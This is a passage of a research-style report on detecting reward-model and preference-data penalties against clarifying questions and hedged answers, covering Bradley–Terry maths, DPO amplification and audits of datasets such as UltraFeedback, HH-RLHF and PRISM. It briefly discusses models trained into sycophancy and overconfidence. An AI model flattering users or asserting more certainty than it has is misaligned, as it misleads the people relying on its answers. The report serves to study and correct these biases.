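# Detecting systematic penalties on clarifying questions in reward models and preference data

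## How a preference against questions can enter a model

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn much of how they respond from comparisons. A person or another AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train the assistant to produce responses like the preferred ones. This method suits qualities that nobody knows how to define with rules, such as tone and clarity, but the assistant also learns the habits of whoever made the choices. Researchers suspect that one of those habits is to favour an immediate, complete answer over a response that asks what the user meant or admits doubt. If the habit is strong enough, training will teach the assistant to stop asking questions, even when it should ask.

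Detecting this penalty means measuring whether a response loses because it asks a question or admits doubt, rather than because it is short, vague, or wrong. This requires a careful definition of what counts as a question.

### One request, four responses

In May 2024 Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, put the request "Who is the highest paid football player?" to three chat models. "Football" means soccer in most of the world and a different game in the United States, and none of the models asked which. Gemini named Joe Burrow, a quarterback on $55 million a year. GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, on around €200 million each. An assistant has at least four ways to respond here:

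- a clarifying question: "Do you mean soccer or American football?"
- a hedged answer: "I'm not sure, but I think it's Cristiano Ronaldo."
- a direct guess: "Joe Burrow, at $55 million a year."
- an answer covering several readings: "In soccer, Ronaldo and Benzema, at about €200 million each; in American football, Joe Burrow, at $55 million."

A clarifying question asks what the user meant or needs, and a hedge marks an answer as uncertain. The two deal with different kinds of ignorance, although both can be described as "expressing uncertainty". The third model, Claude 3 Sonnet, also took "football" to mean soccer, and it named Kylian Mbappé, at about €72 million. A user who replied "soccer" to a clarifying question would still not know whether to believe GPT-4 or Claude, though a hedge would at least have warned them.

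A refusal gives no answer and doesn't ask for information that would lead to one (for example, "I can't discuss people's pay"). A bare "I don't know" also counts as a refusal, because it gives no answer that could be hedged.

Clarifying questions are harder to distinguish from follow-up questions. A follow-up question, such as "Are you comparing pay across sports?", assumes that the assistant understood the request and asks for more on the subject. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) recommends an "O.K." test. If a question sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it, it is probably a clarifying question. The test comes from *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021), which traces it to work by Malte Gabsdil in 2003. When a sergeant reports an accident, the lieutenant can naturally reply "O.K. Who is hurt?",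 so that question is a follow-up. When someone remarks that there are only two people in the class, "O.K., two people?" sounds wrong because the speaker accepts the remark and then queries it.

The simple version of the test sometimes fails. Benotti and Blackburn give the example of a person following directions who says "O.K. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" This sounds fine even though the question clearly checks what the instruction meant, because "O.K." can mean no more than "I heard you". They fix the test by starting with a stronger claim, that the whole request has succeeded. "O.K., I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" sounds odd, as a clarifying question should. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be something like "O.K., I've found your answer." That makes no sense before "Do you mean soccer or American football?" but reads well before "Are you comparing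 pay across sports?"

### From a preference pair to a chat model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a raw language model on example instructions and responses, so that it answers requests instead of just continuing the text. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a reward model. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI followed this recipe for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using about 33,000 prompts for the reward model.

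A preference pair is one prompt with two responses and a label saying which response the labeller preferred. The labeller may be a person or an AI system. Some projects let labellers record how strong the preference was, but developers generally reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. The label is also relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen response need only be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. What a model learns about clarifying questions from a dataset therefore depends on which responses they were compared with. A labeller might reject a question when the other response guessed the user's meaning correctly, but prefer the same question when the guess was wrong.

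Some preference data is built without anyone comparing the two responses in a pair. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a large model and the rejected responses from a much smaller one of the same family. If the large model asks fewer questions than the small one, such pairs will teach a new model to ask fewer questions, even though no labeller judged a question to be worse.

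The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. To connect these numbers to the labels, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 0 between two rewards gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a chance of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. A reward of −2 for a clarifying question therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the reward for another response to the same prompt.

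Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. If labellers choose a direct answer over a clarifying question in 60% of pairs that are otherwise alike, the best-fitting gap in reward is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. This gap is a penalty, meaning the loss in reward, or in the chance of being preferred, that goes with a behaviour when other differences are held fixed. Those differences are hard to hold fixed in practice. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists honesty, tone, format and length among the many things that a reward model compresses into one number. Clarifying questions tend to be short, so a preference for long responses will look like a dislike of questions unless the analysis controls for length.

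The standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for the last step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The chat model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model, to stop the chat model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well. A setting called β scales this penalty.

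Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes each chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The implicit reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model.

Both methods train toward the same optimum, at which a mild preference can become a nearly total one. At that optimum, the chat model gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the starting model asks a clarifying question 20% of the time on an ambiguous prompt and otherwise answers directly, the penalty of 0.41 from above lowers the ask rate (the share of responses that contain a clarifying question) to about 14% when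 β is 1. When β is 0.1, the value that Zhang and colleagues used in their own DPO training, the ask rate falls to about 0.4%.

Real training stops short of the optimum, so these figures don't predict how often a trained model will ask. But if labellers prefer the response without a question 60% of the time, there is no reason to expect the model to ask 40% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues measured a fall after preference training, but they counted clarifying questions together with follow-up questions and acknowledgements. Developers in 2026 also add other training stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so a finished model that never asks may have learned that in one of those stages.

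### Why judging one turn disadvantages a question

When a labeller chooses between the direct guess about Joe Burrow and the clarifying question, only the guess contains anything the user wanted, namely a name and a salary. The question helps only after the user has replied and the assistant has answered, and the labeller sees neither the reply nor the answer.

Zhang and colleagues speculate that chat models rarely ask clarifying questions because labellers rank candidates for the next turn only. This makes it hard to tell what a question would achieve and may bias labellers towards what the researchers call "complete but presumptuous answers". Zhang's team instead assigned labels after simulating the later turns. Shaikh and colleagues offer a similar explanation: people who judge a single step can agree on whether a response is immediately relevant, and datasets come to reward only immediate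 relevance.

The training step also ignores later turns. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, each episode is one prompt and one response, and the response doesn't affect the next prompt. A clarifying question therefore gets no reward for leading to a good answer two turns later. Longer conversations in the data are only limited help, because labellers usually give a preference only on the final prompt.

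A labeller who did not write the prompt may also miss its ambiguity. Someone who reads "football" and thinks of soccer will find an answer about Ronaldo correct and a question about which sport rather pointless. Users who meant the other sport don't get to label the responses. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and label the responses, though Lambert's concern is flattery rather than ambiguity.

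The timing problem mostly does not affect hedges, since the labeller can see the whole hedged answer at once. But the labeller may not know whether the hedge is deserved. "I'm not sure, but I think it's Cristiano Ronaldo" is better than a flat assertion if the fact is uncertain and worse if it is well established, and the labeller has to check to find out which. A dataset could easily penalise clarifying questions but not hedges, or the reverse, so an audit should measure the two separately.

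### When a question is worth asking

None of this makes a preference for direct answers wrong. Often the direct answer really is better, and a simple model shows when.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong answer is worth 0. A guess that is right with probability p is worth p on average. Asking a question leads to the right answer, but the time and annoyance of an extra turn reduce its value by c, so asking is worth 1 − c. A question is warranted, and the assistant should ask it, when 1 − c exceeds p, meaning that the question's expected benefit to the user outweighs the time and annoyance of the extra turn.

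Suppose that 60% of the people who type the football request mean soccer, that the assistant knows the answer for both sports, and that an extra turn lowers the value of the answer by 0.1. Guessing soccer is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9, so the question is warranted. If the user instead writes "Who is the highest paid NFL player?", the probability that the assistant's best guess is right rises to perhaps 0.95. Guessing is then worth more than asking, which is still worth 0.9, so a labeller is right to mark down a clarifying question on that prompt.

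*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this rule. The value of a question is the expected worth of the best action after the reply minus the worth of the best action now, and the assistant asks only if that value exceeds the cost of asking. In the simple model the value is 1 − p, so the rule reduces to the same inequality. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

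The general form also accounts for the stakes. Dong and colleagues made a correct animal guess worth 1 and a correct diagnosis worth 10. At 95% confidence, asking about the animal gains at most 0.05, less than the 0.1 deducted for asking, while asking about the diagnosis can gain 0.5. No single confidence threshold gives the right decision in both cases. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) takes a related approach to the questions people ask one another, treating them as a balance between caution and the pressure to act.

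The simple model overestimates the value of asking for several reasons. One is that it assumes the assistant will answer correctly once the user has replied. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found that fine-tuning quickly taught a model when to ask, but that its final answers remained much less accurate, even when it had correctly chosen between asking and answering. If the answer after the reply is right only with probability s, asking is worth s − c. In the football case, s would have to exceed 0.7 for asking to be worthwhile.

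It also assumes that a wrong guess is worth nothing. Very often the user types "no, American football" and gets the right answer a turn later. If that extra turn causes a loss of d, guessing loses (1 − p) × d on average, while asking always loses c. With p at 0.6, asking is better only if d is more than two and a half times c. This seems to me the best defence of assistants that guess, but it works only where the user can spot the mistake and undo it. A user who has never heard of Joe Burrow may quickly notice a wrong guess about football, but a wrongly booked flight is harder to undo.

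The model also leaves out the fourth response, which answers for both sports. The user reads one extra clause and needs no extra turn, so for this request it probably beats the clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues mention it as an option when there are few possible readings; it would be impractical with twenty.

Asking fewer questions does not necessarily serve users worse. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-generation assistant trained with rewards for recovering details that the user wanted but had left out. For example, someone who wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue cares more about the table than the food, so a question about the wood is more useful than one about the menu. In a study with 76 people, the trained assistant helped users get closer to a target image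 with significantly fewer questions.

A penalty on clarifying questions can be appropriate when the prompt is clear, so an audit has to measure it separately on clear and ambiguous prompts. In a hypothetical test set, half the prompts are ambiguous enough to warrant a question and half are clear. One reward model scores a question 3 points below a direct answer on the clear prompts and 1 point above it on the ambiguous ones. Another scores it 1 point below on both. Both models have an average penalty of 1 point, but on the ambiguous prompts the first gives the question a 73% chance of being preferred, and the second gives it 27%.

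## Counting questions and hedges in preference datasets

The simplest way to look for a penalty is to mark every response in a preference dataset that shows a chosen behaviour, then compare how often the behaviour appears among the preferred and the rejected responses. This requires only a copy of the dataset and a way to recognise the behaviour, with no reward model or training run.

Shaikh and colleagues counted questions in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that many developers of open chat models have used. They found a question in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones. The odds of a response containing a question (the share with one divided by the share without) were about 0.160 on the preferred side and 0.225 on the rejected side. The odds ratio is 0.71, where 1 would mean that questions were equally common on both sides. The chi-squared statistic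 was 484.08, which means the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The gap is real, but a dislike of clarifying questions is only one possible cause. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4's ratings, which may differ from people's. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,000 comparisons that human experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo had all labelled. All three favoured longer responses, with a preference of about 0.31 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo on a scale from −1 to 1. A short question may therefore do worse with an AI labeller than with an expert, even if neither penalises questions as such.

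The count also includes every kind of question. Shaikh's team searched for any question in the responses, so "Do you mean soccer or American football?" counted the same as "Would you like more examples?" or a line from a quiz that the user had asked for. Separating these takes a classifier, whose accuracy can depend heavily on its prompt. In the same paper, GPT-4 classified turns from tutoring, emotional-support and persuasion conversations. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, it scored 0.40 out of 1 at recognising clarifying questions when given instructions alone, and 0.85 when the prompt also included worked examples.

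### Comparing responses to the same prompt

UltraFeedback responses come in preference pairs, but the published chi-squared value is about what an ordinary test would give if the 62,000 chosen and 62,000 rejected responses were unrelated. McNemar's paired test (1947) uses only the pairs in which exactly one response has the behaviour. If that response is chosen in b pairs and rejected in c, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c).

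The gap is large enough that the paired test would also rule out chance, but pairing can change the estimated size of the penalty. If the two responses in a pair contained questions independently of each other, only the preferred one would have a question in 11.2% of pairs and only the rejected one in 15.8%. The ratio b/c would be 0.71, the same as the odds ratio. But some prompts lead almost any model to ask a question, so both responses probably contain one more often than independence implies. If both contain one in 8% of pairs, the two shares fall to 5.8% and 10.4%, and b/c falls to 0.56. The response with a question would then win 36% of the pairs where only one has it, instead of 42%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a penalty of 0.58 in reward instead of 0.34, and the published percentages are compatible with either value.

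Findeis and colleagues used a paired test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a prompt to two models and vote for the better response. For each of 10,000 conversations from mid-2024, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the response that showed more of a given trait, or marked the trait as irrelevant. Ties aside, a trait's strength is the share of all pairs in which the response with more of it won, minus the share in which that response lost. Ending with a follow-up question had a strength of −0.03 and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had −0.05, compared with +0.10 for making more confident statements and +0.16 for verbosity.

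A strength of −0.03 means about 300 more losses than wins in 10,000 pairs. It depends on both how much voters dislike the trait and how often the two responses differ in it. If they differed in 5,000 pairs, the response with the follow-up question won 47% of them. If they differed in only 1,000, it won 35%, which is a substantial penalty despite the small strength. None of the researchers' 40 traits is a clarifying question, so the result doesn't transfer directly. They also measured each trait separately, without holding length fixed.

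### Hedges in human-labelled data

Hedges use a fairly small stock of phrases, which makes them easier to search for. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected 105 "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure", and 76 "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", from models' answers to exam questions. They turned these into search patterns and revised them until hand checks showed more than 90% accuracy. They used the patterns to search four preference datasets, including Anthropic's *Helpful and Harmless* data and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. They treat the labels as human, but some may not be, since one dataset is called *Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise*.

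| Behaviour | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Odds ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any question | 13.77% | 18.35% | 0.71 | Shaikh and colleagues |
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | 0.89 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.92 | Zhou and colleagues |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of added certainty. The rates support the second claim, because strengtheners were slightly more common among rejected responses. They give weaker support to the idea that raters treat the two differently, since both odds ratios are slightly below 1 and close together.

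In head-to-head comparisons, hedged responses won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than responses with strengtheners, while plain responses won 9% more often than those with strengtheners. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if hedged and strengthened responses trail plain ones by the same margin, they should win equally often against each other, without an 8% gap. The three comparisons draw on different pairs, so differences in the prompts or the answers could explain the mismatch. The bias against hedges is plausible, and an open reward model trained on these datasets also scored hedged answers lowest, but the counts alone show a small effect.

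These counts also don't show that hedging caused the rejections. In Zhou's exam tests, answers with a weakener were right 32% of the time, and answers with a strengthener 53%. If hedged answers in the preference data are also wrong more often, a labeller who checks facts and is indifferent to hedging will still reject them more often.

Patterns can also mark responses incorrectly. A phrase that signals doubt in an exam answer may be part of the story in a summary, and Zhou's team warns that other kinds of text may need different patterns. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a sensible check in which a language model marks at least 20% of the responses again and the auditor reports how often the two methods agree.

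Using an AI marker doesn't remove the problem. Findeis and colleagues compared the confidence of GPT-5.1-Chat's answers with GPT-4o's. On the same answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a strength of −0.12 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave +0.44, so which model looked more confident depended on the marker.

### How length and quality mislead a count

Even if every response is correctly marked as having the behaviour or not, the counts can give the wrong answer when the behaviour tends to occur with something else that labellers care about. Two invented datasets show how. Each has 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response has the behaviour.

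| Invented pairs | Number | Wins for the response with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question, much shorter than the other response | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| Clarifying question, similar length | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| **Clarifying question, all pairs** | **1,000** | **340 (34%)** |
| Hedge, in the more accurate answer | 600 | 420 (70%) |
| Hedge, both answers equally accurate | 400 | 140 (35%) |
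| **Hedge, all pairs** | **1,000** | **560 (56%)** |

These labellers dislike short responses, not clarifying questions. Clarifying questions win only 34% of the time in a simple count, but they win half the time against responses of similar length. The labellers do penalise hedges, which a simple count would miss. Hedged answers win 56% of the time overall, but only because hedges mostly appear in the more accurate answer. When both answers are equally accurate, the hedged one loses 65% of the time.

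Length can also hide a penalty on questions. Longer responses have more room for a question, and labellers tend to prefer them. If the preferred responses in UltraFeedback are longer, checking whether each response contains any question will have understated the penalty. Counting questions per 100 words would correct for this, but it would give a one-line clarifying question an extremely high rate. For clarifying questions, it works better to record whether each response contains one and control for length separately.

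*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports average lengths of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones. Even when the averages are this close, lengths can still differ by hundreds of characters in the few pairs where one response is a clarifying question. The paper also finds that neither length nor similarity of meaning alone can separate chosen from rejected responses, and concludes that several features together drive the choice.

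### Estimating several effects together

Comparing only responses of similar length works for one confounder. With several, the matching pairs soon run out, and auditors use regression instead.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this to find out whether human choices reward flattery. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful, more concise, more polite and so on, through 23 features. Each judgement became a number φ: +1 if response A had more of the feature, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were alike. The researchers then fitted

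P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward gap split by feature. Each α is the effect of one feature when the others are equal. Fitting it to the invented hedges above, with accuracy as the second feature, gives −0.62 for the hedge and +1.47 for greater accuracy. Without its hedge, the more accurate answer would have won 81% of the time instead of 70%.

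On the real data, a single feature changed a response's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. The two features most relevant to hedging are "authoritative" and "rigorous". GPT-4's instructions described authoritative responses as confident, commanding or forceful, and possibly lacking nuance, and rigorous ones as thorough, nuanced and exhaustive. A hedge would usually make a response less authoritative but might make it more rigorous, so neither effect measures hedging. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the labellers' choices, though authoritativeness was a better predictor in some robustness checks.

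Sharma and colleagues left out one feature at a time, refitted the model and checked how much the other effects changed. Any audit can do the same with length. If the effect of asking a question changes sharply when length is left out of the regression, much of the pattern in the simple count was due to length.

Sharma's list has no feature for asking questions, but *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes one. The paper fits the same kind of regression to Chatbot Arena votes, with 29 features and a separate fit for each type of request. The feature, "interactive", covers asking the user for more information and raising follow-up questions. It was among the three features people liked least in creative writing, knowledge questions, coding and miscellaneous requests. But on 459 requests with unclear intent, "clarify intent" was among the three they liked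 most.

People may dislike questions in general but welcome them when the request is ambiguous. These results don't establish that, because "clarify intent" also credits relevant information and reasonable inferences, so a good guess can score well without asking anything. A response that does ask can score on both features, so its total effect is the sum of the two. People also disliked responses that "admit limits", but Li's team defined this as saying "I cannot do something" or admitting a mistake, which is closer to a refusal or an apology than to a hedge.

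Controlling for more variables can hide part of the penalty on clarifying questions. A clarifying question is short and less informative because it doesn't yet contain the answer. A regression that holds informativeness fixed compares the question with answers that tell the user equally little, which removes much of the question's real disadvantage from the estimate. The effect without controls for length and informativeness is the better guide to whether training will discourage asking, since a reward model that penalizes short responses will also penalize short questions. The effect with those controls helps show whether the remedy should target questions or length.

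A crude control for length can also leave some of the confounding in place. Li and colleagues recorded a difference in length only when the shorter response had fewer than 70% as many words as the longer one. A 15-word question and a 200-word answer are therefore coded the same way when each is compared with a 300-word answer. If the 185-word difference between them affects labellers' preferences, the regression may wrongly attribute that effect to the question.

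Sharma and colleagues used a prior (an assumption about the effects, set before fitting) that pulls every effect strongly towards zero. This does little harm to features that differ in thousands of pairs, but it can hide the effect of a rare one. Suppose an auditor added clarifying questions to the list of features, 300 pairs differed only in that feature, and the response with the question won 40% of them. With the same prior, the most probable effect would be exactly zero. With the weaker prior that Li's team used, the estimated chance of winning would be about 43%. An audit of clarifying questions therefore needs a weak prior or far more pairs that contain them.

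Counting and regression can't find a behaviour that the auditor did not think to name, so some researchers use automatic feature discovery. A list of features can predict choices accurately and still omit a behaviour. Sharma's 23 features predicted 71.3% of unseen human choices, almost matching the roughly 72% of a preference model with 52 billion parameters, even though none of them concerned asking questions. If 2% of pairs compared a clarifying question with an answer and labellers rejected the question 80% of the time, a model that guessed at random on those pairs would lose only 0.6 percentage points of overall accuracy.

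## Finding the penalty without naming it in advance

Automatic feature discovery draws candidate features from the responses instead of a predefined list. Software searches a dataset for ways in which the two responses in a pair regularly differ, a language model describes each difference, and a regression estimates which differences are associated with a response being preferred. If asking questions affects labellers' choices, it should appear among those differences.

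*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to seven public preference datasets and found features related to asking questions in five of them. The estimates range from a heavy penalty on Reddit to a slight advantage in another dataset, and interpreting them correctly requires some knowledge of how the method works.

### From a pair of responses to 32 features

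An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva's team used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per text. They embedded both responses in a pair and subtracted one list from the other:

e(difference) = e(A) − e(B)

Whatever the responses share, such as being about football, mostly cancels out. The remainder describes how they differ, but none of the individual numbers in it can be interpreted.

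To make it readable, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that turns its input into a list of features, most of them zero, and learns to rebuild the input from that list. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent one recognisable difference. This autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for an average pair. A feature is positive when response A shows more of something, negative when B does, and zero when they don't differ in it. If A names Joe Burrow and B asks "Do you mean soccer or American football?", a feature for answering directly would be positive, and it would become negative if the responses were swapped.

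The team trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset without using the labels, so the features show which preferences a dataset can measure. Labels can't reveal a preference about asking questions if the two responses never differ in whether they ask one. Community Alignment, one of the seven datasets, has 31 usable features, and none concerns asking questions. Such a feature did appear in PRISM, whose annotators had the same instructions. Its absence from Community Alignment doesn't mean that the annotators there were indifferent to questions.

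Next, GPT-5 looked at five pairs in which a feature was especially strong and described the difference between the responses in a phrase. It did this five times per feature, with different pairs each time. GPT-5-mini then tested each description on 300 new pairs by marking which response fitted it better. The researchers kept the description whose marks correlated best with the feature's values, and dropped the feature if that correlation wasn't statistically significant.

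That test is lenient, because with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average correlation across features was 0.33. A feature described as "asks clarifying questions" may therefore be active in many pairs where neither response asks one. Movva and colleagues recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading examples with a range of feature values.

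### What a win-rate change means

The last step uses the labels. For each feature separately, the researchers fitted

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, α allows for a general tendency to choose A, and β is the effect of the feature with length held fixed. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effects of 23 features together, but this regression controls only for length. If responses that ask questions also tend to be vague, β will include the effect of vagueness.

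To get a more readable number, the team refitted the regression with only the sign of the feature. They replaced z with 1 when A had more of the feature and 0 when B did, and left out pairs that didn't differ in it. The win-rate change is the average difference between A's predicted chance of winning in the two cases:

win-rate change = average of [σ(α + β + γℓ) − σ(α + γℓ)], where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

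Going from 0 to 1 moves the feature from B to A, rather than adding it to a response that lacked it. A change of +7% means A wins 7 percentage points more often when A has the feature than when B has it. Because the researchers put the responses in random order, the response with the feature wins about 53.5% of such pairs and the other wins 46.5%.

### Features about asking

The table lists every feature that mentions questions or clarification. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's *Helpful and Harmless* data, and LMArena is the newer name of Chatbot Arena. PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics, with responses from 21 models. The Reddit data contains comparisons between people's comments on the same post, and Tulu 3 is the preference mixture for the open model of the same name. Some features describe asking and others describe not asking, so the last column converts the change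 into an approximate win rate for the response that asks.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change | Pairs that differ in it | Significant | Wins for the side that asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7% | 24% | Yes | 46.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4% | 10% | Yes | 48% |
| HH-RLHF | Specific details: targeted clarifying questions, suggestions, resources | +6% | 5% | Yes | 53% |
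| HH-RLHF | Asks the user "why" | +4% | 8% | Yes | 52% |
| HH-RLHF | Generic closing question ("Anything else?") | +8% | 9% | Yes | 54% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification instead of giving information or advice | +3% | 9% | No | 51.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks for clarification when unclear about the question | 0% | 13% | No | 50% |
| HH-RLHF | Terse answer with no elaboration or follow-ups | −1% | 21% | No | 50.5% |
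| HH-RLHF | Guidance, resources or clarifying questions instead of personal opinions | −3% | 13% | No | 48.5% |
| PRISM | Follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5% | 27% | Yes | 47.5% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice without asking for clarification or elaborating | +31% | 19% | Yes | 34.5% |
| Reddit | Doesn't ask follow-up questions | −9% | 11% | Yes | 54.5% |
| LMArena | Answers immediately without clarifying questions | −3% | 25% | No | 51.5% |
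| LMArena | Clarifying questions, context or caveats before answering | −4% | 11% | No | 48% |
| Tulu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing or unclear | +4% | 11% | Yes | 52% |

Except on Reddit, these effects are small. In HH-RLHF, 24% of pairs set direct advice against a clarifying question, and direct advice wins 7 percentage points more often. That gives questions about 170 more losses than wins per 10,000 pairs, a Bradley–Terry penalty of 0.14. Training can still magnify this penalty. If a model starts by asking on 20% of ambiguous prompts, a penalty of 0.14 would lower that rate to about 6% at the optimum when β is 0.1. Here β is the training setting from the DPO example, not the regression coefficient.

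The HH-RLHF rows give mixed results on whether asking helps, partly because they describe different kinds of question. "Why?" sounds natural after "O.K.", so it is usually a follow-up question. "Anything else?" comes after an answer and doesn't replace one. Labellers favoured both, and marked down generic requests to hear more. The only sign that they rewarded good clarifying questions is the +6% for targeted ones, which is weak evidence because the same feature covers concrete suggestions and resources that labellers would probably like anyway.

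HH-RLHF also includes requests for help with harmful acts. If someone wants to hurt a neighbour, annotators may prefer a response that asks why because the other response gives instructions. In a separate check, the team trained an autoencoder on this dataset and found a feature for questioning "the user's intentions and motives", which fits this explanation.

Two rows seem to describe opposite behaviors, but both values are positive. Giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions has +7%, and asking for clarification instead of giving advice has +3%. If both descriptions were exact, one value would have to be negative. The +3% isn't significant and may be noise. The two features may also be active on different pairs, with descriptions too short to show how those pairs differ. Either way, quoting only the +7% would make the dataset look more consistent than it is.

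LMArena's two features have the same problem. The feature for answering without a clarifying question is at −3% and the one for asking is at −4%, but neither result is significant, and the second feature also covers caveats. These results give no good evidence of a preference in either direction. *Feedback Forensics* found a slight dislike of closing follow-up questions in votes from the same site, which doesn't contradict these results because such questions usually come with an answer.

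Reddit's +31%, the largest number in the table, is one of the hardest to interpret because the feature combines being concise, being direct, not asking for clarification and not elaborating. Comments with follow-up questions did better than those without, so Reddit users don't simply dislike questions. Controlling for length may also have inflated the figure. If longer comments tend to win, a concise comment that wins exactly half the time does better than its length predicts, so it would appear to have an advantage.

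Reddit's labels are also a questionable guide to what the person asking for help would want, because they come from upvotes and most voters didn't write the post. A clarifying question mainly benefits the poster, while other readers want to see an answer.

The Tulu 3 feature is the closest to a warranted question because its description includes missing or unclear information. The response that asks wins about 52% of the time. In the same dataset, coherent and fluent language has +43%, so some of the losing responses must have been very poor. A clarifying question that beats garbled text might still lose to a competent guess.

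In these results, the larger win-rate changes aren't always the significant ones. Tulu 3 also has a feature for fulfilling requests that violate content guidelines, and its win-rate change of +10% isn't significant. This is probably because the significance test uses the feature's full value, while the win-rate change uses only its sign.

### Features about uncertainty

The penalties on uncertainty are larger, but most of these features include more than hedges.

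| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change | Pairs that differ in it | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of giving a direct, specific answer | −14% | 23% | Yes |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10% | 12% | Yes |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than uncertainty or neutrality | −8% | 22% | Yes |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing (disclaimers, hypotheticals, attribution to others) | −21% | 22% | Yes |
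| LMArena | Neutral or noncommittal reply that doesn't engage | −2% | 6% | No |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8% | 12% | Yes |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1% | 12% | Yes |

The HH-RLHF feature and the first PRISM feature describe expressing uncertainty instead of answering, which is closer to a bare "I don't know" than to a hedge. Labellers could dislike that without objecting to hedges. Movva and colleagues connect the HH-RLHF result to Zhou and colleagues' finding that training on this data makes models overconfident. A model might well learn from such pairs to avoid all expressions of doubt, but the −14% doesn't show that labellers wanted it to.

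PRISM suggests that people's judgment of an uncertain response depends heavily on the response it is compared with. Its annotators rejected uncertainty when the other response answered the question, but they preferred uncertainty or neutrality to a definitive opinion. Many of their conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion, on which a confident verdict may be annoying. They also disliked responses that declined to express any view on controversial topics (−14%).

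The remaining dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, focuses on harmful requests. Definitive answers or guidance have +9% against responses that hedge or refuse, which again mixes two behaviours. Another feature, "uses hedging and tentative language instead of direct, assertive statements", measures almost only hedging. It has +3%, and the difference isn't significant. So the feature closest to this report's definition of a hedge shows no penalty, although a set of harmful requests is a poor place to look for one.

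### Using the same definition in every dataset

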